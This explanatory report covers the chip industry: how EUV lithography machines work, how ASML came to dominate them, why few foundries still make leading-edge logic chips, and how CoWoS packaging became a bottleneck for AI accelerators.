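Multiple patterning is a workable but expensive substitute for EUV at 7 nm, and it gets worse at each finer node. Fabs in China depend on it because they can't buy EUV machines. Immersion machines remain essential elsewhere because only the finest layers of a chip need EUV. Nikon still sells immersion machines, so ASML's monopoly covers only EUV.

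### Inside an EUV machine

Air and glass absorb 13.5 nm light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

An EUV machine makes its light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). A first laser pulse flattens each droplet. A second, stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the Sun and gives off EUV light.

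A large curved mirror collects the light, and others shape it and direct it onto the mask, which is also a mirror. A final set of mirrors shrinks the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its bumps would be only millimetres high, according to Works in Progress.

Even so, a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light that hits it. After eleven reflections, counting the mask, about 2 percent of the light remains (0.7¹¹). The machine needs a very powerful source to get enough light to the wafer, and for years ASML's source was far too weak.

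A weak light source slows the machine, and shortening exposures to make up for it worsens the pattern. An EUV photon has 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose of energy contains one fourteenth as many photons. When few photons land on a tiny feature, chance variation in their number can roughen its edges or break a line. CXRO lists this variation among its main research problems. With a brighter source, a fab can use a larger dose without slowing down.

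The finished machine has about 100,000 parts and weighs around 180 tonnes. It travels in 40 containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

### How ASML joined the American programme

Japan had an early lead in EUV. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the telephone company NTT, produced the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, but most of the audience didn't believe them when he presented them. American national laboratories took up the idea soon afterwards, and Intel approved $200 million for its own research in 1992.

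In 1996 budget cuts threatened the laboratories' work. Intel responded by organising a consortium of chipmakers, EUV LLC, which began in 1997 and invested more than $270 million over six years. Members bought shares, which gave them priority access to the machines. They also got full ownership of the inventions, whereas companies in such partnerships with the government usually receive only a non-exclusive licence.

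EUV LLC still needed a company to build the machines. It was open only to American firms at first, and the one established lithography company that joined was Silicon Valley Group, which had about 5 percent of the market. The members worried about depending on such a small supplier, so they let in ASML, which had about 20 percent. ASML first had to promise to open an American research centre and buy 55 percent of the components for machines sold in the United States from American suppliers. According to Works in Progress, nobody enforced the promise about components.

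Nikon and Canon remained excluded from the American EUV research effort because US officials and companies feared Japanese competition. ASML brought its own European research group, which included the German optics maker Zeiss, into the effort in 1999. In 2001, after a US government review, ASML bought the toolmaker Silicon Valley Group. The purchase left ASML as the American consortium's only toolmaker, although the consortium had admitted ASML to avoid relying on a single small one.

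Exclusion from the consortium hurt the Japanese companies, but it seems unlikely to have decided the race. They lacked the consortium's patents and its full-scale prototype, the first machine to show that 13.5 nm light could print dense features on a chip. But that prototype was still far from a product, and the companies had years to catch up. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, describes Japan's own national EUV programmes, in which they could still take part. Nikon suffered a more damaging setback in ordinary DUV lithography.

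### Nikon's losing bet on 157 nm light

Around 2000, the industry needed to print finer patterns than it could with the 193 nm machines of the day, which had air between the lens and the wafer. Nikon backed a new light source with a wavelength of 157 nm. Ordinary lens glass absorbs and distorts this light, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is expensive to polish and can crack when it heats up.

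Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, urged ASML to keep the 193 nm light and put water under the lens. Water slows light and shortens its wavelength by a factof about 1.44, so 193 nm light has a wavelength of about 134 nm in water. That is shorter than 157 nm in air, and ASML could keep its existing lasers and most of its lens materials. The formula uses the wavelength in air, so the benefit of the water appears as a larger NA. With k₁ at 0.28 and an NA of 0.93, about the most a dry lens can manage, 157 nm light gives a half-pitch of 47 nm, whereas immersion eventually reached 40 nm.

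Nikon dropped the 157 nm project in 2005, when ASML already had 53 percent of the market. ASML's machines were also faster because they had two wafer tables and could measure one wafer while printing another. According to Works in Progress, ASML could charge $55 million for a machine when Nikon's equivalent cost $30 million. By 2010 ASML had about two thirds of all lithography sales, which alone would put the market's concentration index above 4,400.

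This income mattered because EUV was losing money and would for years to come. By some estimates, the industry had spent more than $20 billion on it by 2014. ASML could fund its EUV work with profits from immersion machines, while Nikon and Canon had to fund theirs from a shrinking share of the market during and after the financial crisis.

Sources differ on when Canon and Nikon stopped developing EUV machines. Canon had stopped by 2009. According to some accounts, Nikon stopped around 2011, but it was still writing about EUV in its 2013 annual report, where it admitted that progress had not gone as planned. It didn't mention EUV in later annual reports.

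### What ASML's customers paid for in 2012

In July 2012 ASML invited its largest customers to pay for research and buy its shares. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed. The table gives the terms from ASML's announcements. Intel's payment for shares and TSMC's research pledge are calculated from the totals.

| Customer | Research pledge | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | 15% | about €2.5 billion |
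| TSMC | about €275 million | 5% | €838 million |
| Samsung | €276 million | 3% | €503 million |
| Total | €1.38 billion | 23% | €3.85 billion |

Only the research pledges were new money for ASML to spend. ASML (2012) announced that it would return the entire €3.85 billion from the share sale to its other shareholders. It paid them the cash and combined their shares into a smaller number, so the total number of shares stayed about the same. The company kept none of the proceeds, although Works in Progress describes the sale as partly a desperate attempt to keep the research going.

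The pledges were still substantial, at €276 million a year over five years, when ASML was spending about €155 million a quarter on research and development. But Intel set aside €553 million of its pledge for machines to handle 450 mm wafers, according to ASML's July 2012 announcement, and chipmakers later abandoned the move to that size. That left at most €827 million for EUV from all three customers.

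The three investors got no exclusive rights to the results, and their shares carried no votes except in unusual circumstances. Intel also promised to order early EUV machines, which gave ASML some assurance of having buyers. The deal helped ASML finish a machine that probably no longer had a serious competitor. It can't explain why Canon left, or why Nikon stopped if it had really stopped by 2011.

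### From prototype to production

By October 2012, customers had exposed more than 23,000 wafers on six pre-production EUV machines. The patterns were good, but the machines were slow, which ASML (2012) attributed to the light source. That month it agreed to buy the light source's developer, Cymer of San Diego, for about $2.5 billion. ASML said the customers' programme made the purchase easier, though the cash from the share sale did not pay for it.

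Solving the problem took time even after ASML bought Cymer. The target was a source of 250 watts, enough to print 125 wafers an hour. Engineers from ASML and TSMC worked together on a more modest goal of 500 wafers a day for a month, an average of 21 an hour. They redesigned the droplet generator to make tin droplets about half as large that gave the same amount of EUV light. Smaller droplets throw off less debris, so less tin builds up on the mirror that collects the light, and the machine can run longer before the mirror needs replacing.

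Chipmakers began investing heavily in EUV in 2018. The first products with EUV-made chips, two Samsung phones, went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, once expected volume production in 2006, and he told a workshop in 2019 that he had been off by 13 years.

### Why a second maker is unlikely soon

A competitor would first need parts. ASML had about 5,100 suppliers in 2025 and bought in around 80 percent of its materials by value, according to its *Strategic report*. Most suppliers make parts that another firm could learn to make, but a few have no obvious replacement. ASML owns Cymer outright and holds 24.9 percent of the chip-optics business of Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. The German company Trumpf makes the lasers that hit the tin, and its vice chairman has described Trumpf and ASML as practically a merged company.

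A newcomer could more easily obtain the supplies that fabs use alongside the machine. VerWey lists several makers of EUV photoresist and two Japanese makers of the blank plates for masks, AGC and Hoya. Chipmakers and their suppliers developed these materials together over many years, and a second EUV machine could in principle use them too. But the newcomer would have to develop its own versions of the parts inside the machine, unless Zeiss and Trumpf agreed to supply a competitor to their largest partner in the field.

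A competitor would need more than the parts, because much of what makes an EUV machine reliable, such as the smaller tin droplets, came from running it. ASML's staff also stay for a long time. Martin van den Brink, for example, joined in 1984 and was still its technology chief when he retired in 2024. A competitor could hire some of these people, but would have trouble matching whole teams that had spent decades on the same problems.

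ASML also learns from machines already in use. At the end of 2021, customers had 127 of its latest-generation EUV machines, and they have far more now. ASML's engineers service them, and its measuring instruments and software track errors on printed wafers and correct later exposures. A new company would start without this experience, and a chipmaker would have to risk expensive wafers to help it learn. Outsiders can't easily tell how large this advantage is, since neither ASML nor its customers publish the data.

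Few EUV machines are sold each year. ASML expects to ship about 65 standard ones in 2026. Each costs around €250 million, so an entrant that won a fifth of those orders would take in a little over €3 billion a year. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, although that covered all its products. Few investors would finance a decade of losses for that revenue. China's government has reasons other than profit for wanting a machine, and engineers there have built EUV prototypes.

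ASML relies on single suppliers, so trouble at one of them could stop all production of EUV machines. Some critical modules, including the droplet generator, come from the United States, which gives the US government a way to influence a Dutch company.

### What ASML can supply now

ASML doesn't publish a price list. VerWey gives a reported price of $350 million for an EUV machine in 2023, while Works in Progress says only that they cost more than $120 million. The company's sales suggest a figure in between. ASML sold €11.6 billion of EUV machines in 2025 and expected EUV sales to grow by about 45 percent in 2026, according to a July interview with its chief executive and finance chief published by ASML (2026). That growth would bring sales to about €16.8 billion, or €260 million for each of the 65 standard machines. The average price of a standard machine would be somewhat lower, because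 the total also includes a few of the more expensive High-NA machines.

Some chip layers that take two or three exposures on a standard EUV machine can be printed in one on a High-NA machine. High-NA machines print 175 wafers an hour, compared with 220 for the latest standard model. In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to use High-NA machines in volume production by 2025, but it later moved that forecast to 2027. By the end of 2025 customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on them, mostly to develop new processes. In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using High-NA machines to make some of its most advanced products, which were already on sale. Other chipmakers are still deciding when to adopt them.

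Demand for all kinds of ASML machines has grown faster than the company can expand. At the end of 2025 it had €38.8 billion in unfilled machine orders, more than its total sales of €32.7 billion that year. It now expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. In the third quarter it sold 113 new lithography machines of all types, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), up from 86 in the second.

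In its second-quarter results, ASML said it planned to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 a year, and was considering another 30 percent increase in 2028, to about 110. By October it expected demand to exceed even that capacity in both years, and it was looking for ways to add more in 2028. Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

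ASML made a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter, so money is not the main obstacle to faster growth. In 2022, when it was trying to raise production from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, the head of its EUV factory said the hardest part was getting suppliers to expand. Customers can get some extra output sooner by upgrading machines they already own. Many of the upgrades are mainly software, so installing them doesn't stop a machine for long.

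## Why did so few companies keep making the most advanced logic chips?

ASML can sell its EUV machines to almost any chipmaker outside China, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel use them to make logic chips in volume. In 2001, more than 20 companies made the most advanced logic chips. Each new node cost more to develop than the last, and most of those companies didn't have enough orders to earn the money back.

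### How many companies made each node

In 2001, the most advanced node was 130 nm, and many companies made chips at it, including AMD, IBM, Texas Instruments, Toshiba, Fujitsu and STMicroelectronics. By the 32 and 28 nm nodes, around 2010, roughly ten companies remained. Published counts differ by a few because some include companies that made only small batches. From 14 nm onwards, only a few companies remained.

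| Node | Start of volume production | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2014–2016 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries |
| 7 nm | 2018–2019 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| 5/4 nm | 2020–2023 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| 3 nm | 2022–2024 | Samsung, TSMC, Intel |
| 2 nm | 2025–2026 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC |

The table leaves out SMIC of China, which reached 14 and 7 nm after the leading chipmakers had moved to newer nodes. It also matches Intel's nodes to their nearest equivalents, since companies choose their own node names. Intel's 10 nm is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). Intel's newest node in production is 18A (the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre), and 14A comes next.

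TSMC gets most of the orders for the most advanced logic chips, although the number of companies making them has not fallen since 2018. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) expected TSMC's first in the third quarter.

### Why designers gave up their fabs

Most chip companies once designed their chips and made them in their own factories, or fabs, as Intel and Samsung still do. TSMC, founded in 1987, offered to make chips for anyone and sold none of its own. This let companies like Nvidia design chips without owning a fab. The industry calls such companies fabless (ITIF, *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, 2024).

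The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) points out that a fab needs a large staff of trained engineers, as well as money and several years of building. A chip designer that owns a fab has to keep it busy with its own products, even when they sell badly. A foundry is safer because it has many customers, and when one orders less, another may order more.

Designers also had to trust the foundry, because they give it each chip's detailed layout and their sales forecasts. TSMC doesn't compete with its customers, whereas Samsung sells phones that compete with Apple's, and Intel sells processors that compete with AMD's.

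AMD gave up its fabs in 2009, and they became GlobalFoundries, a foundry owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment company, now called Mubadala. Every company that gave up its fabs moved its orders to a foundry. According to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*, this shift has strengthened the largest foundries, above all TSMC. BIS (2023), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, reports that by 2023 six companies, led by TSMC and Intel, owned over 60 percent of the world's chip plant and equipment by value.

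### Why more wafers mean cheaper chips

The cost of making a wafer has a fixed part and a running part:

cost per wafer = fixed cost ÷ wafers made + running cost

The running cost covers the materials, power and labour for each wafer. Developing the node is the largest cost that stays the same however many wafers the foundry sells. If development costs $10 billion and the foundry has five years to earn it back, making 60,000 wafers a month gives it 3.6 million wafers over which to spread that cost, or about $2,800 each. At 180,000 wafers a month, development adds about $930 to each.

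A foundry that wants three times the output needs about three times as many machines, so its machine cost per wafer depends mainly on how much of the time they are in use. Yole Group estimates that the world's foundries used 73 percent of their capacity in 2025. At that rate, a fab's machines cost 37 percent more per wafer than they would if it were full (1 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.37). But AI chips kept TSMC's 5, 4 and 3 nm lines full in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce research reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*.

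Volume also improves yield. If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of chips that have none is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A phone processor covers about 1 cm², and the main chip in a large AI accelerator covers about 8 cm². With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82 percent of the phone processors have no defects but only 20 percent of the accelerator chips. Designers save many of the others by including spare circuits and switching off damaged ones. Even so, a high defect rate hurts AI chips far more than phone chips.

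Engineers find the causes of defects by studying finished wafers, so a foundry that makes more wafers tends to solve its problems sooner. If each doubling of total output removes a fifth of the defects, a foundry with three times its rival's output would have 30 percent fewer defects at any given date, or 0.14 per square centimetre instead of 0.2. The next table combines these effects for an 8 cm² chip, assuming a running cost of $4,000 a wafer and 64 chips per wafer. All the figures are invented.

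| | Smaller foundry | Larger foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Development cost per wafer | $2,778 | $926 |
| Total cost per wafer | $6,778 | $4,926 |
| Chips without defects | 20% | 33% |
| Cost per good chip | about $525 | about $237 |

The larger foundry's wafers cost 27 percent less to make, but its working chips cost 55 percent less. It can use that advantage to win more customers, whose orders widen the gap. It can also keep its prices up and spend the profit on the next node.

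TSMC has mostly kept its prices up. It charges about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer and $20,000 for a 3 nm one, and gives no discounts even to large customers, according to 鲍 in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*. Its gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. At these prices, a rival with higher costs could undercut TSMC, as long as enough of the rival's chips work.

### Who dropped out, and why

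IBM made advanced chips mainly for its own servers, which didn't sell in large enough numbers to fill a modern fab. In 2014 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip business. GlobalFoundries got two fabs, IBM's development teams and their patents, and planned to use them to compete with TSMC and Samsung at 7 nm.

On 27 August 2018, GlobalFoundries abandoned its plan to make 7 nm chips. Its technology chief, Gary Patton, told Shilov and Cutress (2018), in *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, that the reasons were financial and that the process had no technical problems. The company had one leading-edge fab, with a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month, and older 14 nm products already filled it. To compete on cost, it would have needed another large fab or a big extension. Shilov and Cutress estimated that this, together with another node or two, would cost $10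 billion to $15 billion.

Mubadala, which owned GlobalFoundries, had already spent well over $20 billion on the company in ten years. Sales had grown from $4.1 billion in 2013 to $6.2 billion in 2017, but GlobalFoundries still wasn't profitable, and Mubadala did not want to put in more money.

Starting production at 7 nm would also, in effect, have committed GlobalFoundries to paying for 5 nm and 3 nm, because chip designers plan several products ahead and few would choose a foundry that had no later processes to offer. The company therefore cancelled its research on those nodes along with 7 nm, although it had already installed two EUV machines.

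The technical work may not have been going entirely well. In June 2018 the company promised to start raising 7 nm output in the second half of the year. By August it didn't expect to finish its customers' first designs until the fourth quarter, which made that promise nearly impossible to keep. AMD, its most important customer, had designed its first 7 nm product for TSMC from the start. But a delay and the loss of AMD's order would have made the financial problem worse, so both are consistent with Patton's explanation.

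The decision left TSMC and Samsung as the only foundries at the leading edge, since Intel made hardly any chips for other companies. GlobalFoundries turned to specialised chips on older nodes. In the second quarter of 2026 it was the world's fifth-largest foundry, one place behind Taiwan's UMC, which had also stopped pursuing the leading edge, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026).

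Intel's trouble is harder to explain by scale, because Intel had more leading-edge capacity than any other company when it began work on 10 nm. It first planned to ship 10 nm chips in about 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019. It had tried to shrink the circuits a great deal in one step, using multiple patterning instead of EUV, and too few of the chips worked. TSMC chose an easier target, and its comparable 7 nm process was in volume production in 2018. Intel's next node was also late.

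A company can learn from high-volume production only once its process is good enough to run at high volume. Intel had the money and the orders, but it could not use them to improve its 10 nm process while that process was stuck in development. It also had no other foundry's process available for its main processors, while AMD could move its designs to TSMC. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) attributes TSMC's lead in advanced chipmaking partly to these years of delays at Intel.

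### How Apple's orders helped pay for TSMC's lead

Apple used to buy its iPhone processors from Samsung, its main competitor in phones. In 2014 it moved most of the work to TSMC, starting with the 20 nm processor in the iPhone 6. Apple has since been the first large customer for most of TSMC's new nodes.

Phone processors are a good product for a new node because they are small, so a fair share of them work even when there are still many defects. Apple also needs a lot of them. If it sells 200 million phones a year and gets 500 good processors from each wafer, it needs 400,000 wafers a year, or about 33,000 a month. Apple's phone processors alone would then fill more than half of a fab like the one GlobalFoundries had in 2018.

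Apple releases new phones every September, so TSMC could plan its new fabs around a large order with a known date. TSMC still had to pay for the fabs before the phones went on sale, but with much less risk that they would sit idle. Apple's payments then helped finance the next node. When Apple moved to that node, TSMC could offer the older one to other designers, having solved most of its early problems and recovered some of its cost.

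Nvidia and AMD benefited from this arrangement. Their accelerators use large chips, which are expensive to make on a process with many defects, and both companies have usually adopted a node some time after Apple. Outsiders can't calculate how much of TSMC's investment Apple's orders covered because the contract terms are secret. TSMC also had other big customers for phone chips, such as Qualcomm.

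AI chips now give TSMC much of the demand for advanced manufacturing that iPhone chips gave it in the 2010s. In the second quarter of 2026, AI chips filled the 5, 4 and 3 nm lines, and preparations for the new iPhones added to demand. TSMC also earned its first revenue from 2 nm chips that quarter. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that TSMC has raised its target for 3 nm capacity alone to 165,000 wafers a month. That is close to the capacity of the larger foundry in the invented example, and nearly three times what GlobalFoundries had when it stopped pursuing the most advanced chips.

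### TSMC's share depends on what is counted

TSMC earned a record 72.5 percent of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent, SMIC 5.4 percent and UMC 3.9 percent. These four shares give a concentration index of about 5,340, equivalent to a market with fewer than two equal-sized suppliers. The remaining foundries would add very little to the index.

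This market includes cheap chips for cars and household appliances, made on nodes that are decades old. For advanced nodes alone, the research group Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share of production at about 90 percent. *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry* (Cambou, 2026) points out that people often quote the two figures together, and they are easy to mix up. The 90 percent figure is the relevant one for AI accelerators, though it depends on which nodes count as advanced.

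A third measure, which the research firm IDC calls Foundry 2.0, also counts packaging and the output of companies that make their own non-memory chips, such as Intel. Zeng expects TSMC to have 44 percent of this broader market in 2026. The lower figure doesn't mean Nvidia has more choice, because most of the added companies don't make chips like Nvidia's.

TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose 5.5 percentage points to 69.9 percent in 2025, while Samsung's was 7.2 percent, according to figures posted on SemiWiki. TSMC's revenue grew by 36 percent that year, and the combined revenue of all other foundries grew by 8 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* attributes the difference to TSMC's volume at the leading edge, its price increases and its advanced packaging.

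TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nodes of 7 nm and below brought in 79 percent of its wafer revenue, including 33 percent from 3 nm and 8 percent from 2 nm, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. This means 2 nm brought in somewhat less than $3.7 billion. Samsung's entire foundry business had earned $3.3 billion in the previous quarter, so TSMC was probably already making about as much from its newest node as Samsung made from all of its nodes.

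### What Samsung and Intel can make

Samsung lost customers at 3 nm because too few of its chips worked. Its 2 nm process also started badly, with a yield of about 30 percent in mid-2025. According to the Korean press report that 鲍 cites, the yield rose above 50 percent in January 2026 and was close to 60 percent by late September. The first 2 nm product was Samsung's own Exynos 2600 phone processor, which in some tests used more power than Qualcomm's latest chip for the same task. Samsung is preparing an improved version of the process that should cut power use by 25 percent.

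A yield near 60 percent on a phone chip doesn't mean that Samsung could make large accelerator chips at a similar rate. If the phone chip covers 1 cm², a chip eight times as large would have no defects less than 2 percent of the time (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017), because all eight square centimeters would have to be free of them. Spare circuits would make many of the defective chips usable, and designers can split a large chip into smaller ones. But Samsung would probably still need far fewer defects to match TSMC's costs on an accelerator.

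Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November 2026 that 18A's yield was 70 percent but, as Rojas notes, didn't specify which measure of yield he meant. Intel makes its Panther Lake laptop processors on 18A, so the process clearly works in volume. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that it is also getting cheaper.

That loss comes from having too few outside customers. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Intel's foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that the company subtracted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions. If nearly all of those sales were the foundry's, outside customers paid it only about $0.4 billion, or roughly 1 percent of TSMC's revenue.

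### Which AI designs they have won

TSMC makes Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs, AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Even Intel had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 accelerator. The main exception is Huawei, which can't use TSMC and relies largely on SMIC. Nvidia also lists Samsung as a foundry, but not for its main data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips finds that TSMC makes nearly all the leading-edge ones, mostly in Taiwan.

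Samsung's biggest success is with Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract for its next generation of AI chips. Samsung has brought forward the start of production at its new fab in Taylor, Texas, to make them (Farooqui, 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*). Tesla designs these chips mainly to run AI models in cars and robots. The order is evidence that a demanding customer trusts Samsung with an advanced AI design, but not yet evidence about the accelerators that train frontier models.

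Larger orders may follow. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) mentions possible 2 nm orders from Broadcom, which helps Google and others design their accelerators. *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google are also considering Samsung. Customers have reportedly booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity until 2028, which gives both companies a good reason to look elsewhere.

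Intel's position is weaker. *Inside Intel's new Arizona fab* (Newsio, 2025) reports that Intel itself was still the only major customer for 18A in December 2025. On 18 November 2026 Tan announced the first outside customer, which will use 18A-P, an improved version in small-scale trial production since June. Intel hasn't named the customer or disclosed the order's size. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Japanese designer Socionext had already announced in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel hasn't explained how the two announcements fit together. Neither deal is known to involve an AI accelerator.

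Intel's 14A process, planned for volume production after 2027, has attracted more interest. Intel has announced that Terafab, a chip factory project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, will use it. Mujtaba's *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel’s Foundry Business* treats this as a major win, but Terafab has yet to make chips with 14A. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and four other large buyers are evaluating the process, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026). Big chip designers have good reason to evaluate a second foundry, if only to get better terms from TSMC, so these evaluations are weak evidence of how many will order. Intel named no new outside customer for high-volume 14A production in its third-quarter results.

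Samsung is now a real alternative to TSMC for some AI chips, and Intel might become one later in the decade. Neither has announced an order for the main data-centre accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. Each foundry's process has its own design rules, so a designer moving a chip from TSMC to another foundry has to redo much of the layout, pay for new masks and test the result. Once the logic chips are finished, it takes roughly another 16 weeks before the accelerators ship, according to Epoch AI.

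Villpress explains that Intel would also have to spend heavily on 14A well before outside customers paid for any chips, whereas TSMC and Samsung usually expand once several large customers have committed. If Intel waits for orders, it will have no capacity to offer, but if it builds first, its fabs may stand empty. GlobalFoundries faced a similar choice in 2018, though Intel has its own processors to make and raised $23 billion from investors in 2026.

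Intel's clearest deal with a large cloud company is for packaging chips rather than making logic chips. In November 2026 Microsoft announced that it would use Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, for chips it designs for its own data centres.

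## How did packaging become a bottleneck for AI chips?

Microsoft's packaging deal with Intel is unusual because most designers of AI accelerators have TSMC both make and package their chips. Packaging was once a cheap part of chipmaking, in which a contractor put a finished chip into a protective case and added electrical contacts. Packaging AI accelerators became so difficult that from 2023 onwards a shortage of packaging capacity limited how many could be built.

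### Why an accelerator needs several chips side by side

A standard EUV or immersion machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at once. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after another word for the mask. The main chip in a large accelerator already covers about 800 mm², so a designer who wants much more computing power has to join two or more chips. High-NA EUV machines can expose only half as much area at once as standard machines.

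A much larger chip would waste a lot of silicon even if machines could print it in one exposure. If 20 percent of 8 cm² chips are free of defects, only 4 percent of 16 cm² chips would be at the same defect rate. A designer can instead test 8 cm² chips and join two good ones.

Memory is the other reason. Eight HBM4 stacks have 16,384 data lines in total. The wires in an ordinary package are roughly 10 micrometres wide, too wide for that many to fit between neighbouring chips. Wires on silicon can be less than a micrometre wide, but such thin wires weaken a signal over short distances, so the HBM has to sit within a few millimetres of the logic.

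### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate, which is also the order of the work. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes two main steps. TSMC first bonds the logic chips and HBM stacks to an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that it makes on a wafer. It then bonds the interposer to a substrate, a stiff board with coarser wires that carry power and signals to the rest of the server.

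The first step is harder. Each chip has thousands of tiny solder bumps on its underside, and every bump has to line up with its contact on the interposer. TSMC heats the bumps to join them, fills the gaps with resin and cuts the wafer into separate units. After the second step, it tests the finished package.

The original interposers were made entirely of silicon. TSMC prints their wiring with lithography machines, so any interposer larger than the reticle limit needs several exposures that line up exactly. A newer version, CoWoS-L, uses a resin interposer with small pieces of silicon only where the chips need the densest wiring, which makes large interposers easier to produce.

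Manufacturers test the logic chips and memory stacks before joining them, but the tests miss some faults, and joining the parts causes new ones. Silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package and crack its joints. Once the resin has set, it is rarely practical to remove one bad memory stack without damaging its neighbours, so the manufacturer usually has to throw away the good logic chips and the other stacks too.

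As with the layers of an HBM stack, each extra part lowers the yield. The table compares a package of 10 parts (two logic chips and eight HBM stacks) with one of 30:

| Chance that each part survives | Yield with 10 parts | Yield with 30 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 98% | 94% |
| 99.0% | 90% | 74% |

The two yields in the middle column are close to those reported for TSMC and Intel. According to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026), TSMC's yield is above 98 percent on packages 5.5 times the reticle limit, while Intel's latest technology had reportedly reached about 90 percent. TSMC plans to start making packages 14 times the limit, with 20 HBM stacks, in 2028. The last column suggests how much harder it will be to make packages with that many parts.

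### From one main customer to a shortage

TSMC introduced CoWoS around 2011. The first important customer for CoWoS was Xilinx, an American designer of reprogrammable chips, which used it to join four smaller chips into a product that would have been too large to make well in one piece. Few other designers thought the interposer was worth its cost.

The first graphics card with HBM, which AMD sold in 2015, didn't use CoWoS. UMC made its interposer and ASE, a Taiwanese contract packager, assembled the package. Nvidia chose CoWoS for its first HBM accelerator the following year. Orders stayed modest until the success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, set off a rush for Nvidia's accelerators.

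In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the industry was short of CoWoS capacity, not of AI chips. TSMC could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to ease within a year and a half. TSMC then expanded this capacity very quickly, but demand grew just as fast.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. The figures below up to 2025 are benchmarks that Epoch AI took from SemiWiki and TrendForce. Later figures are forecasts from TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026), Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

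| Date | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 130,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (forecast) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 |

If the 2026 forecast is right, capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years. The forecasts also fit TSMC's public statements. In May 2026 it said it expected its capacity for CoWoS and a related stacking technology to grow by more than 80 percent a year through 2027. At 80 percent a year, capacity would grow from 70,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to about 126,000 at the end of 2026 and 227,000 at the end of 2027.

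The number of accelerators grows more slowly than the number of wafers because packages keep getting bigger. A square interposer of 5.5 times the reticle limit is about 69 mm on each side, and nine of them fit on a wafer in a simple grid. At 14 times the limit, each side is 110 mm, and only three fit. To waste less space, TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC is speeding up this work while it expands CoWoS.

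### Was packaging really the limit?

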